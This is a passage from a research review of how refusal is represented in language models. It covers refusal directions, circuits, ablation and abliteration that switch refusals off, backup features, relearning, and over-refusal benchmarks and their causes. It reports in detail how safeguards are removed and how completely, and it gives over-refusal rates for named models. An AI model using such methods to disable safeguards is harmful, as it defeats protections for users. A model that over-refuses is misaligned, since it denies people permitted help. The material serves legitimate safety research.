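*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) gives the best evidence that one component accounts for most of the effect. The study looked for the circuit in Qwen2.5 7B that produces the refusal component. A circuit is a set of internal connections that together carry out part of the model's computation.

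The researchers measured the log-odds of refusing at the end of each prompt, averaged over 64 harmful requests. The average was normally 4.9, or about 140 to 1 in favor of refusal. They then disabled 3,000 of about 261,000 connections in the earlier part of the network, choosing those that seemed most important for the refusal component. The average fell to −9.7, or about 17,000 to 1 against refusal. Disabling random sets of the same size had little effect on the log-odds.

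Next they left the 3,000 connections disabled and restored only the component along the refusal direction at a middle layer, which is one number for each token of the prompt. The log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94.2 percent of the loss, so the disabled connections must have affected refusal almost entirely through that component.

That result is impressive, but it comes from one model and from a measurement taken before the model had written anything. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also caution that the connections that carry the effect of an artificial intervention may not be the ones the model normally uses.

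In their work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, pushing the model along a sycophancy direction clearly changed how sycophantic it was. But when the model was instructed to be sycophantic, replacing only the component of one layer's activations along that direction removed about 30 percent of the instruction's effect. Replacing all of that layer's activations removed about 81 percent. So a direction can be effective for changing a behavior while accounting for less than half of what normally produces it.

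The refusal and sycophancy tests differed, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, refusal seems unusually concentrated in a single direction. Not every trait can be accounted for nearly as well this way, so the success of ablation reflects something about refusal, not just the method.

### Backup features

Refusal may nevertheless have backup mechanisms. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for sets of features whose removal made a model answer harmful requests. They found 110 such features in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B.

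Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the requests where they supposedly mattered, but removing them still made a difference. With the whole set removed, Llama answered 70 percent of harmful requests and Gemma answered 33 percent. With only the active features removed, those shares were about 43 and 12 percent. The inactive features probably switch on when the active ones are gone and help keep the refusal going, which researchers call a hydra effect.

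The team also forced some of the dormant features on while asking Gemma harmless questions. At a low strength, Gemma described meditation as "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at a higher strength it refused to discuss the topic.

The evidence has weaknesses. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn quite different features, and many of the features in this study seemed to concern punctuation or programming rather than harm. But if the backups are real, refusal is sturdier than the ablation results suggest, at least against damage to individual parts. If the backups work through the same direction, they would not help against directional ablation, which erases the component along that direction wherever it appears.

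### Models that reason in writing

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a refusal another place to form. In an ordinary chat model, the decision to refuse has to be in the activations by the time the answer begins. A reasoning model can first write that a request is dangerous, and that sentence becomes part of the text it is continuing.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how this affects attempts to suppress refusal. They took 100 harmful requests that a reasoning version of Llama 8B always refused, and pushed the model's activations away from refusal by subtracting a fixed amount, rather than setting the component to zero as ablation does.

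The model complied with 39 to 43 percent of the requests when it kept its original reasoning and rewrote only the final answer. It complied with 70 percent when its reasoning was removed, and with 94 percent when it wrote new reasoning under the same push. When it was given this new reasoning without the push, it still complied with 48 percent.

Written reasoning that leads toward refusal therefore seems to restore some of the refusals that the push removed, and reasoning that leads toward compliance seems to keep some of its effect after the push ends. Llama 2's system prompt may have helped in a similar way, since in both cases text in the context kept a model from complying after researchers had interfered with its activations. However, Yang and colleagues studied only one model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning caused these effects.

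*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) examines four reasoning models with different training histories. Three were distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, went through reinforcement learning in which a judge scored the safety of its answers. The study is therefore one of the few relevant to whether refusals learned from scores differ from refusals learned by imitation.

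The models formed refusals differently. The researchers selected requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. In one of the distilled models, the first sentence or so of reasoning often determined whether it refused. One opening sentence could lead to refusal in all 15 continuations, while another with nearly the same meaning led to almost full compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually, and Reblitz-Richardson also reports that this model's written reasoning can make it more or less likely to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its full function, but the models also differed in size, so training may not explain the difference.

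Ablation did not show a comparable difference. On 487 test requests, some of them borderline, it reduced refusal in all four models. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate fell from 93.4 percent to 3.5 or 7.0 percent, depending on how the researchers calculated the direction. The distilled models' rates fell from between 30 and 60 percent to between 0.4 and 10 percent. These results give no sign that GPT-OSS-20B's refusals, which were learned from scores, were harder to switch off.

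The intervention did more damage than in ordinary chat models, though. Performance on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning questions typically fell by 5 to 30 percent of its original level. Results were less consistent on 24 requests that all four models had always refused. In one version of the experiment, about 40 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's runs on these requests never reached an answer, and some got stuck in loops or turned into gibberish.

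### Does a single control point make refusal less like avoidance?

Refusal in most of these models is shallow in the sense that a small, well-chosen change removes much of it. Ablation is a poor way to test whether refusal is also persistent, which is a separate question.

Suppose two models refuse the same harmless question through the same direction, and developers start rewarding both for answering it. The first stops refusing within a few updates, while the second goes on refusing for thousands, like the dog that keeps jumping. Ablation would still stop both refusals equally well, because it acts on the component they pass through on the way to the output. Ablation involves no learning, so it doesn't show how that component would change with experience.

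Ablating the direction does not show that a model has permanently lost its refusals, because they return as soon as researchers stop subtracting the component. Similarly, a dog trained to jump would stop jumping under a local anesthetic, but that would not show that its training had worn off.

Ablation also seems unable to show whether a model learned to refuse from penalties. Arditi and colleagues tested it on Llama and Gemma models, whose developers had used preference optimization, and on Qwen and Yi models, whose developers had relied on fine-tuning. It worked on both groups, so its success cannot be evidence that one kind of training leaves especially weak traces.

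Experiments on animals show that an entrenched behavior need not be hard to switch off. The rodents that kept avoiding even after response prevention are one example, and habits learned for rewards are another. *Investigating habits* describes rats that had run a maze so often that they kept going to a reward even after it had lost its value. When researchers used light to quiet one small area of the cortex during the runs, the rats made about half as many of these trips. According to *Optogenetic dissection of medial prefrontal cortex circuitry*, quieting this area could also replace an old habit with a new one, and quieting it again brought the old habit back, so the old habit had survived while the rats weren't showing it.

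The size of a direction is hard to compare with the size of a brain area. A defender of the objection could correctly point out that a brain area contains an enormous number of cells, whereas a direction is one dimension out of thousands. But a direction is spread across all the numbers in a layer, and the researchers had to erase it at every layer. They could do so only because they had access to the model's activations and had worked out which direction to erase. Nothing in a model's ordinary use or training alters its activations in such a precisely targeted way.

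The ablation results do support the objection in one way. If most refusals pass through a shared component, any training that happens to disturb this component could weaken many of them at once. This might help explain why fine-tuning on harmless data erodes refusal more than it erodes some other abilities. It also fits Asif and Amiri's finding that the response along refusal-related directions shrinks during harmful fine-tuning. If so, refusal would be less persistent in practice because it is concentrated, even though ablation does not measure persistence. A comparison of many models could test whether those with the most concentrated refusals also lose the most refusal after the same harmless training.

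## What is left after refusals are removed, and do they come back?

If an experimenter gives a dog unavoidable shocks until it stops jumping, the dog is still afraid of the signal. A model that has stopped refusing may be similar. It might still represent a request as harmful, or give an incomplete answer without openly refusing. It might also relearn to refuse with much less training than it needed the first time.

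### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those a few tokens later, after the formatting markers that end the user's turn. They first found the typical activations for harmful requests the model refused and for harmless ones it answered. Then they took the model's mistakes, harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused, and checked which group each one's activations resembled more.

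At the end of a request, the model's internal representation depended mainly on whether the request was harmful. The representation of a harmful request resembled those of other harmful requests, even if the model went on to answer it. After the formatting markers that follow the request, the representation depended mainly on whether the model would refuse, and the same request now resembled the ones that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused requests at the second, so a model can apparently refuse a question that it represents as harmless.

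Wrongly refused requests often contain alarming words, but they still resembled the harmless group at the end of the request. This suggests that these groupings may reflect harm more than the vocabulary that harmful requests tend to share.

The researchers also computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to show that the directions do different things.

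Suppose a user wants to make a cake. The researchers ask the model whether this could cause harm, and tell it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No". It answers "Certainly" when the researchers add the harmfulness direction, but still answers "No" when they add the refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged answer as a sign that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment of harm. But "No" is also a typical word in refusals, so the direction could have produced it whatever the model's judgment was. This seems to happen in an example from their slides about making a bomb. The model normally answers "Certainly", but with the refusal direction added it answers "No", which in this test would mean that making a bomb is harmless. The test is therefore good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker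 evidence that the model's judgment survives.

A commenter on the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal. But it must affect more than wording, because models often give harmful answers when it is ablated.

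Reblitz-Richardson got mixed results from the same kind of test. Adding a harm direction reversed 33 percent of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 23 percent at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size.

### Is the surviving recognition a kind of caution?

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged. They used it to build a detector of harmful requests about as good as Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for that purpose. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also reports that the representation of harm was intact in models that were complying with harmful requests.

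Lee and colleagues' tests of base models suggest that a model learns to recognize harm mostly in pretraining, before it is trained to refuse. The recognition that remains after refusals are removed may resemble the fear that remains in a dog after it stops jumping, but it has a different source, because the dog learned its fear from the shocks.

Reblitz-Richardson followed this development in OLMo-3, using snapshots its developer released from throughout training. The study measured how the model represents moral content in general, such as the difference between a story about wrongdoing and a neutral one. The directions that represent this content had nearly settled by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and preference training and reinforcement learning barely moved them further.

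The refusal direction, by contrast, comes mostly from post-training. Its closest equivalent in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the direction in the finished chat model. That is about twice what a suitable random comparison would give, so the base model contained only a weak forerunner.

A model's remaining ability to recognize harm is therefore more like the dog's ability to hear the signal than like its fear of the signal. Still, a model relearning refusal does not have to learn what counts as harmful from scratch.

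### Deflection in place of refusal

A model that no longer refuses but still holds back would be a better sign of remaining caution. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, a November 2026 study of Gemma 2 9B, tested for this with 20 harmful requests and 20 questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each kind of request, then suppressed a few hundred of them at one layer rather than removing the whole refusal direction. Another language model classified each response as an open refusal, a deflection or neither.

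| Responses to 20 requests | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the model, before | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| About the model, after | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful, before | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, after | 70% | 5% | 25% |

For questions about the model, most of the lost refusals became deflections. The share of responses in which a program found typical refusal phrases fell from 100 to 35 percent, but a compliance score rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Counting refusal phrases therefore made it look as if the intervention had removed most of the model's resistance, although the model disclosed hardly any more than before.

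With 20 questions, each one counts for 5 percentage points. Open refusals fell from 13 to 8 and deflections rose from 7 to 10, so the apparent shift toward deflection amounts to three responses. The model already deflected about a third of these questions before the intervention, so deflection was not a new behavior.

Harmful requests followed a different pattern. Five of the six lost refusals became responses that were neither refusals nor deflections. When the researchers suppressed features at a later layer, the harmful requests produced 15 refusals, 3 deflections and 2 responses that were neither. In that test, the model often replaced "I cannot" with impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request".

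Cautious answers also replaced some of the refusals in Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that after refusal was removed from a range of open models, 16.8 percent of responses were neither refusals nor harmful.

One interpretation is that the model's caution is intact and now appears as deflection. Another is that deflection is a weakened refusal, left over because the intervention was only partial. Because the Gemma researchers suppressed only selected features, their results fit both interpretations. Deflection should disappear as the intervention gets stronger if it is just a weakened refusal, but some should remain after open refusals are gone if it depends on something separate.

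The wording of a refusal can also change while the decision to refuse stays the same. When the researchers added the direction associated with harm and asked Gemma about itself, it mostly kept refusing, but its use of terms from a list that included "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. When asked for its safety guidelines, it now declined to assist in "any illegal or harmful activities". Part of the increase came from more formulaic refusals, because the list also contained stock phrases such as "I cannot provide".

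### Optimism and doubt

If refusal draws on a more general caution, removing it might also change how a model behaves on tasks it would never refuse. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with stock market forecasts. Fafuła used a Gemma model and a Qwen model, each in its original form and in a version whose refusal direction someone else had deleted from the weights. Once a week for 18 weeks, each of the four models had to predict whether the shares of each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Each prediction was repeated five times, which made 21,600 in all.

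All four models received the same news, analysis and instructions. The versions without refusals predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. The gap appeared in both rising and falling markets. None of the models had any real skill at the task, so the gap did not reflect better judgment.

Each model also had to write a sentence against its own decision. In these sentences, words of doubt and uncertainty fell after refusals were removed, from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. Concessions, such as "although", became more common. Fafuła chose the word lists only after seeing the data. If concessions count as doubt, Gemma expressed slightly more doubt after the removal than before.

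Fafuła regards these changes as collateral damage. The original models never refused any of their 10,800 decisions, so the edit cannot have uncovered forecasts that refusals had blocked. But Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the refusal direction may represent danger, and deleting a danger signal could make forecasts more optimistic even when the original model would not have refused.

The changes in stated confidence are harder to reconcile with a loss of general caution. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Fafuła argues that a model that loses its inhibitions should become more confident, whatever its family. That is reasonable, although Gemma's change was tiny, and optimism and words of doubt each changed in the same direction in both families.

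The missing comparison is a model with a random direction deleted. If that model also became more optimistic, the cause would be the disturbance itself. If only deleting the refusal direction had this effect, refusal and optimism would probably share part of the network, and adding the direction should make forecasts more pessimistic.

Reblitz-Richardson did make this comparison for moral judgment. Ablating the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604, while ablating random directions left it at about 0.747. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction made almost no difference. So refusal is linked to moral judgment in at least one model, but apparently not in all.

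The question is open for the forecasts. Fafuła tested one task in one language, with modified models from a single supplier whose exact procedure is not public. Such models can differ from their originals in other ways. For example, the modified Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to redo the first run. The greater optimism could also be part of a general tendency to be more agreeable, which a test outside finance might reveal.

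### Relearning refusal

Refusals lost through fine-tuning can return only if the context changes or somebody alters the model again, whereas an animal's fear can return simply because time has passed.

Huang and colleagues added a third stage to their rebound experiments. After the models had learned a behavior and then lost it through training in the opposite direction, the researchers trained them again on the kind of examples used in the first stage.

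The researchers varied the length of the first stage, then began the third stage from versions of the models that matched their original behavior as closely as possible. Models that had practiced safe answers for a long time therefore looked about as unsafe as those that had practiced briefly, but they relearned faster.

The result was the same for positive and negative film reviews, and for the broad misbehavior that models can develop after training on bad advice. In that last case, harmless training seemed to have corrected the model, but it started misbehaving again after only a few updates. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should not judge a model by its behavior alone.

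They suggest that reverse training can bring the rate of safe answers back to where it started without fully undoing the changes in their wording. In the simplest version of their theory, a set of examples pushes a model toward safe answers with a strength of

Σ E(x) × [S(x) − U(x)]

where E(x) is the share of the examples that begin with token x, S(x) is the share of the model's safe answers that begin with x, and U(x) is the same share for its unsafe answers. The sum runs over all tokens.

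In a made-up case, every example begins with "Sorry". Before safety training, the model answers safely 20 percent of the time. Ten percent of its safe answers begin with "Sorry" and none of its unsafe answers do, so the push is 0.1. After safety training and its reversal, the model again answers safely 20 percent of the time, but 60 percent of its safe answers now begin with "Sorry". The push is therefore 0.6, six times as strong as before.

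The narrower wording also strengthens the rebound away from safe answers. But with these numbers, the part of the rebound that depends on safe answers grows only from 0.02 to about 0.08, much less than the push toward safe answers grows.

The experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion weights that had been only lightly trained to follow instructions. Commercial chat models get much more training, including reinforcement learning, and may not relearn in the same way.

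### Repair without retraining

Researchers can also restore refusals without further training. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took the refusal direction from each original Llama 2 or Gemma 2 chat model and wrote it into the weights of versions that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The edit strengthens the signal along this direction mainly when the activations resemble those that harmful requests produce.

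The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered before and after the repair, and the change in refusals of 1,000 harmless requests.

| Fine-tuned model | General harmful requests | Harmful requests in its field | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 to 0 | 28.78 to 11.56 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 to 0 | 17.0 to 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 to 0 | 8.45 to 7.05 | +0.1 |
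| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 to 0 | 20.0 to 5.44 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 to 0 | 71.83 to 7.04 | +1.3 |

Four of the five models had kept nearly all their refusals of general harmful requests, so there was little to restore. The fifth, the financial Gemma, had lost many and regained them. The improvements within each field are restorations only to the extent that the original chat models would have refused the same requests.

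The repair caused few false refusals because the fine-tuned models still responded differently to harmful and harmless requests, and the edit could use that difference. Simply adding the refusal direction to the activations on every request raised false refusals by 88.9 to 98.5 points in these models.

Chhabra and colleagues also examined why the medical version of Llama 2 needed repair. At the layer they edited, the signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker than before. Changes to that layer's own weights explained almost none of the loss, so the weakening must have begun in earlier layers. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model's upper layers can still produce refusals.

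The repair is further evidence that fine-tuning can leave much of the mechanism for refusing intact. It is less clear that the refusals were still latent in the fine-tuned model, because the researchers took the refusal direction from the original model. When they used the fine-tuned medical model's own refusal direction in a simpler version of the edit, it gave less protection against attacks.

### Faster relearning or just faster learning?

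The three-stage experiments resemble studies of faster relearning in animals, but an animal relearns when the original penalty resumes, while Huang and colleagues trained their models on the desired answers again. The models also relearned a film-review task faster, so faster relearning of refusal would not by itself show that refusal is like avoidance.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that a model with a longer first stage has had more fine-tuning overall. It may have become quicker at learning short answers in that format, or it may partly remember the particular examples. Starting the third stage at equal levels of safety does not rule out either possibility.

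A proper control would be a model that spends an equally long first stage on unrelated material. It would then go through the same reverse training, start the third stage with the same refusal rate, and learn to refuse for the first time. Suppose a fresh model needs 200 updates to reach a certain refusal rate, the control needs 80, and the model that once refused needs 50. The model that once refused would need 150 fewer updates than the fresh model, but general practice would account for 120 of that difference, and having learned refusal before would account for only 30.

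The third stage should also include new examples with different wording. A model that relearns quickly only from the old examples has probably retained specific phrases. If it relearns just as quickly from the new ones, it has retained something closer to a disposition to refuse.

Researchers could also test relearning by training two matched models to refuse, one with penalties and one by imitation, then removing refusal from both and bringing the penalties back. The two models' refusal rates would have to be very close when relearning begins. With on-policy reinforcement learning, a model that still refuses one harmful request in 100 would at first relearn about ten times as fast as one that refuses one in 1,000, because it produces ten times as many refusals to reward. A test of 100 requests could easily find no refusals from either model.

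## Is refusal of harmless requests as easy to remove?

The dog's jumping was puzzling only because it continued after the shocks had stopped. The closest counterpart in a language model is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because there too the model has nothing to avoid. But most experiments on removing refusal measure how the model responds to requests it was right to refuse.

Removing a model's refusals wholesale also seems to remove most of its refusals of harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals someone else had already removed. It refused 14 to 20 percent of harmful requests, depending on the test, and 17 percent of a set of harmless requests that are difficult for models. The comparison is rough because it lacks the original model's rates. Developers also have the harder task of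 removing mistaken refusals while keeping the others.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually measure refusal of harmless requests by collecting ones that resemble harmful requests and counting how many a model refuses. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe five such collections. XSTest, the best known, has 250 harmless prompts that people wrote and experts checked. OR-Bench has about 80,000, which a language model generated and several others checked. Researchers often use only its hard subset of 1,319 prompts, which strong models still tend to refuse.

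A model could get a perfect score on any of these tests by answering everything, so researchers also test models on harmful requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor to XSTest with 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 4 percent of the harmless prompts, but it refused only 81 percent of the harmful ones. Qwen2-VL refused 27 percent of the harmless prompts and 91 percent of the harmful ones. It did worst on fiction, refusing over half of the prompts that gave it an imaginary role, such as a mage who can assassinate people with dream magic.

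The same team wrote 30 scenarios, such as an ethics course or a magical world, with 20 prompts for each. Every prompt is harmless within its scenario, though many would be harmful outside it. Qwen2-VL still refused about 70 percent of the prompts on average.

Results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Some teams search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which misses replies that deflect without using one. OR-Bench's scoring instructions include a category for indirect refusals, which offer other suggestions without answering the question.

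### Rates in 2026

In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six leading models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found that they refused almost none of the prompts in the classic over-refusal tests. Jordan separately recorded requests that the companies' safety filters had blocked, so this result concerns refusals by the models themselves.

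Models still often refuse harmless requests in some specialist subjects. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology research prompts 91.7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7 percent of the time, although the test had only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. In *BioFirewall* (2026), where models had to screen biological sequences for risk, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to examine 37 of 100 harmless items, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none.

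Filters seem to cause many of the strangest recent refusals. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which models choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 returned a refusal on 89 percent of calls when the gamble came first and on 1 percent when the sure outcome did. Two slightly older Claude models never refused. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate an environment in text, four Claude models refused between 41 and 80 percent of the items. Nearly all of these refusals came with a notice about restricted cybersecurity content. The test was not designed to measure over-refusal, so some of the items may have involved risky material.

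A filter is separate from the model's weights, so its developer can change it without retraining the model, and fine-tuning the model does not change the filter. Refusals by filters are therefore little help in judging how long the effects of training last. The experiments below concern refusals by models themselves.

### Removing the general refusal direction

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) directly compared removing correct refusals with removing mistaken ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas or judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" The model often refused, though it only had to translate or classify the text.

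The researchers computed the general refusal direction from harmful requests and removed it from the model's activations. They also tried task-specific steering, which adjusts the activations differently for translation than for sentiment analysis. The table shows the share of requests the model refused.

| Requests | Before | General direction removed | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
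| Harmful | 65% | 20% | 30% |
| Harmless tasks with alarming text | 55% | 25% | 0% |

In a separate measurement, removing the general direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent.

Removing the general direction therefore reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, by 45 percentage points against 30. The difference is smaller relative to the starting rates, since removal eliminated 69 percent of the correct refusals and 55 percent of the mistaken ones. By either measure, a developer who wants to reduce over-refusal would want the opposite result, with mistaken refusals falling more than correct ones.

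Task-specific steering eliminated over-refusal, so these mistaken refusals were not hard to remove in themselves. It worked better for this than removing the general direction, but it was not very selective, because it also eliminated more than half of the correct refusals.

To find out why the general direction worked less well on over-refusal, Maskey and his co-authors computed an over-refusal direction, which points from harmless requests that the model answered toward harmless requests that it refused. Its cosine similarity to the general direction was 0.41 at a middle layer, so removing the general direction removes only about 17 percent (0.41²) of a shift along the over-refusal direction. Over-refusal still fell by more than half, perhaps because many of these requests were borderline and a small reduction was enough to get them answered.

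The over-refusal direction also differed from task to task. In the middle layers, refused translation requests were represented much like other translation requests and not much like harmful requests. Refused harmless requests varied along more dimensions than refused harmful ones, although some of this variation may come from the tasks rather than from refusal.

The first dataset contained only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. The researchers later extended it to 12 kinds of task and 3,725 prompts. Llama refused 37 percent of the harmless translation requests and 24 percent of the requests to pick out keywords, but less than 2 percent of the requests to shuffle words or label parts of speech. Refusal evidently depends on the task as well as on how alarming the text is.

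The removal experiment used only this one model, and the geometry looks different in others. In the larger dataset, the similarity between the two directions was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. Maskey and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between tasks a single best direction could capture. In Llama, it captured 80 percent for harmful refusals but only 47 percent for over-refusals. The figures were 79 and 75 percent in Qwen2.5 7B, and 74 and 67 percent in Gemma. Over-refusal may therefore be much less distinctive in other models. With a similarity of 0.90, removing the general direction would remove about 81 percent of a push toward over-refusal, so in Gemma it might work almost equally well on both kinds of refusal.

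### Harmless words in harmful examples

Models over-refuse partly because harmful training examples contain harmless wording. Suppose a model learns to refuse a request for help creating a video with fake testimonials. Most of the words, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video", are harmless, but training also makes refusal more likely after them. Xue and co-authors call such wording a refusal trigger.

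They extracted triggers by having another model remove the harmful part of each training request. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for the steps to access the cabinet "legally and securely". They also had the model rephrase each trigger in ways that were less and less like the original. The loosest version of the cabinet trigger asked how to obtain documents safely from an office.

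They then trained the Llama 3 model that had lost its refusals to refuse harmful requests again. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests the model refused before this training, after training on refusals alone, and after training on refusals mixed with helpful answers.

| Harmless request | Before | Refusals alone | Refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
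| Close paraphrase | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| One element dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

A model trained only on refusals learns to refuse nearly everything, so the last column is more informative. In that column, refusal falls as the wording moves away from the harmful examples, as the trigger account predicts. The researchers also found that, in Llama 2's activations, harmless requests the model refused resembled the triggers more closely than those it answered.

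### Stock phrases

The wording of the refusals matters as well as the wording of the requests. Kim and Kim trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the harmful requests the same and varied only the answers. The percentages of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered appear below. The two figures for harmful requests come from two tests.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmful |
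|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39 | 2 and 2 |
| Reasons with the refusal at the end | 60 | 2 and 4 |
| Stock refusal alone | 48 | 3 and 2 |
| 15 different refusals, then reasons | 55 | 2 and 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 2 and 4 |
| Reasons alone | 71 | 2 and 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80 | 4 and 5 |

Dropping the refusal phrase raised the share of harmless requests the model answered from 39 to 71 percent, and the model still refused almost all harmful ones. Reasons that named the action, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than those that called it "this kind of behavior".

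The polite opening "Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with danger, but it caused almost as much over-refusal as a stock refusal did. Any fixed opening seems to give the model a shortcut, because during training the model only has to decide whether a request calls for that opening, and a single alarming word is often enough to decide it. Kim and Kim examined which words most affected the start of the answer. In the XSTest cases they inspected, it was a risky word 61 percent of the time for the model trained on stock refusals and never for the model trained on reasons alone.

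Kim and Kim tested this link to single words in another experiment. They chose five words (*drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*) and trained a separate model for each. The stock refusal appeared only in answers to the roughly 51 harmful requests that contained the chosen word, while answers to all other harmful requests gave only reasons. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions about each word.

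The model with refusals tied to "shoot" answered 72 percent of the harmless questions about shooting, compared with 88 percent for a model trained on reasons alone. It answered the "kill" and "steal" questions about as often as that model did. Refusals tied to "drug" and "steal" had similarly specific effects, lowering the answer rates for those words by 10 and 12 percentage points. The drop for "kill" was only 6 points, or three questions. The rate for "money" fell from 60 to 36 percent, but it also fell to 42 percent in the models with refusals tied to other words, so most of that drop was not specific to "money".

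This experiment is good evidence that a stock phrase can lead a model to associate a word with refusal. It doesn't show that commercial models learn to over-refuse this way, since their developers use far more varied data and several further stages of training.

### Why both kinds of refusal rise together

Lu and her co-authors explain this more generally by how an update for one request affects another. They trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As the models became safer, they also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The two larger models came to respond safely to more than 90 percent of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20 percent of the harmless look-alikes.

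The researchers tracked how likely the smallest model was to refuse individual requests, including a question about how to get rid of people the user dislikes and one about how to eliminate jobs at a company. Partway through training, the probability of refusal reached about 10 percent even for ordinary requests, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms.

Each request has a gradient, a list showing how strongly a change to each weight would affect the model's tendency to refuse it. An update that teaches the model to refuse request A also changes its response to request B, by approximately

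step size × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Take a made-up model with only two weights. Let the gradient be (3, 1) for a harmful request, (2, 2) for a harmless look-alike and (0, 1) for an ordinary request. With a step size of 0.1, one update on the harmful request raises the log-odds of refusing it by 1.0. The same update raises the log-odds by 0.8 for the look-alike and by 0.1 for the ordinary request.

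Suppose the developers then correct the mistake by training the model to answer the look-alike. One update of the same size lowers the log-odds of refusing the look-alike by 0.8, back to where they started. It also lowers the log-odds of refusing the harmful request by 0.8, which leaves only 0.2 of the original gain. The similarity that spread the refusal to the look-alike also spreads the correction back to the harmful request. So even when over-refusal is easy to remove, it can be hard to remove without also weakening refusal of harmful requests.

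Lu and her team measured this similarity for 25 harmful requests, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. The similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes was high and hardly changed during safety training. They conclude that the models acquired it in pretraining, before anyone trained them to refuse.

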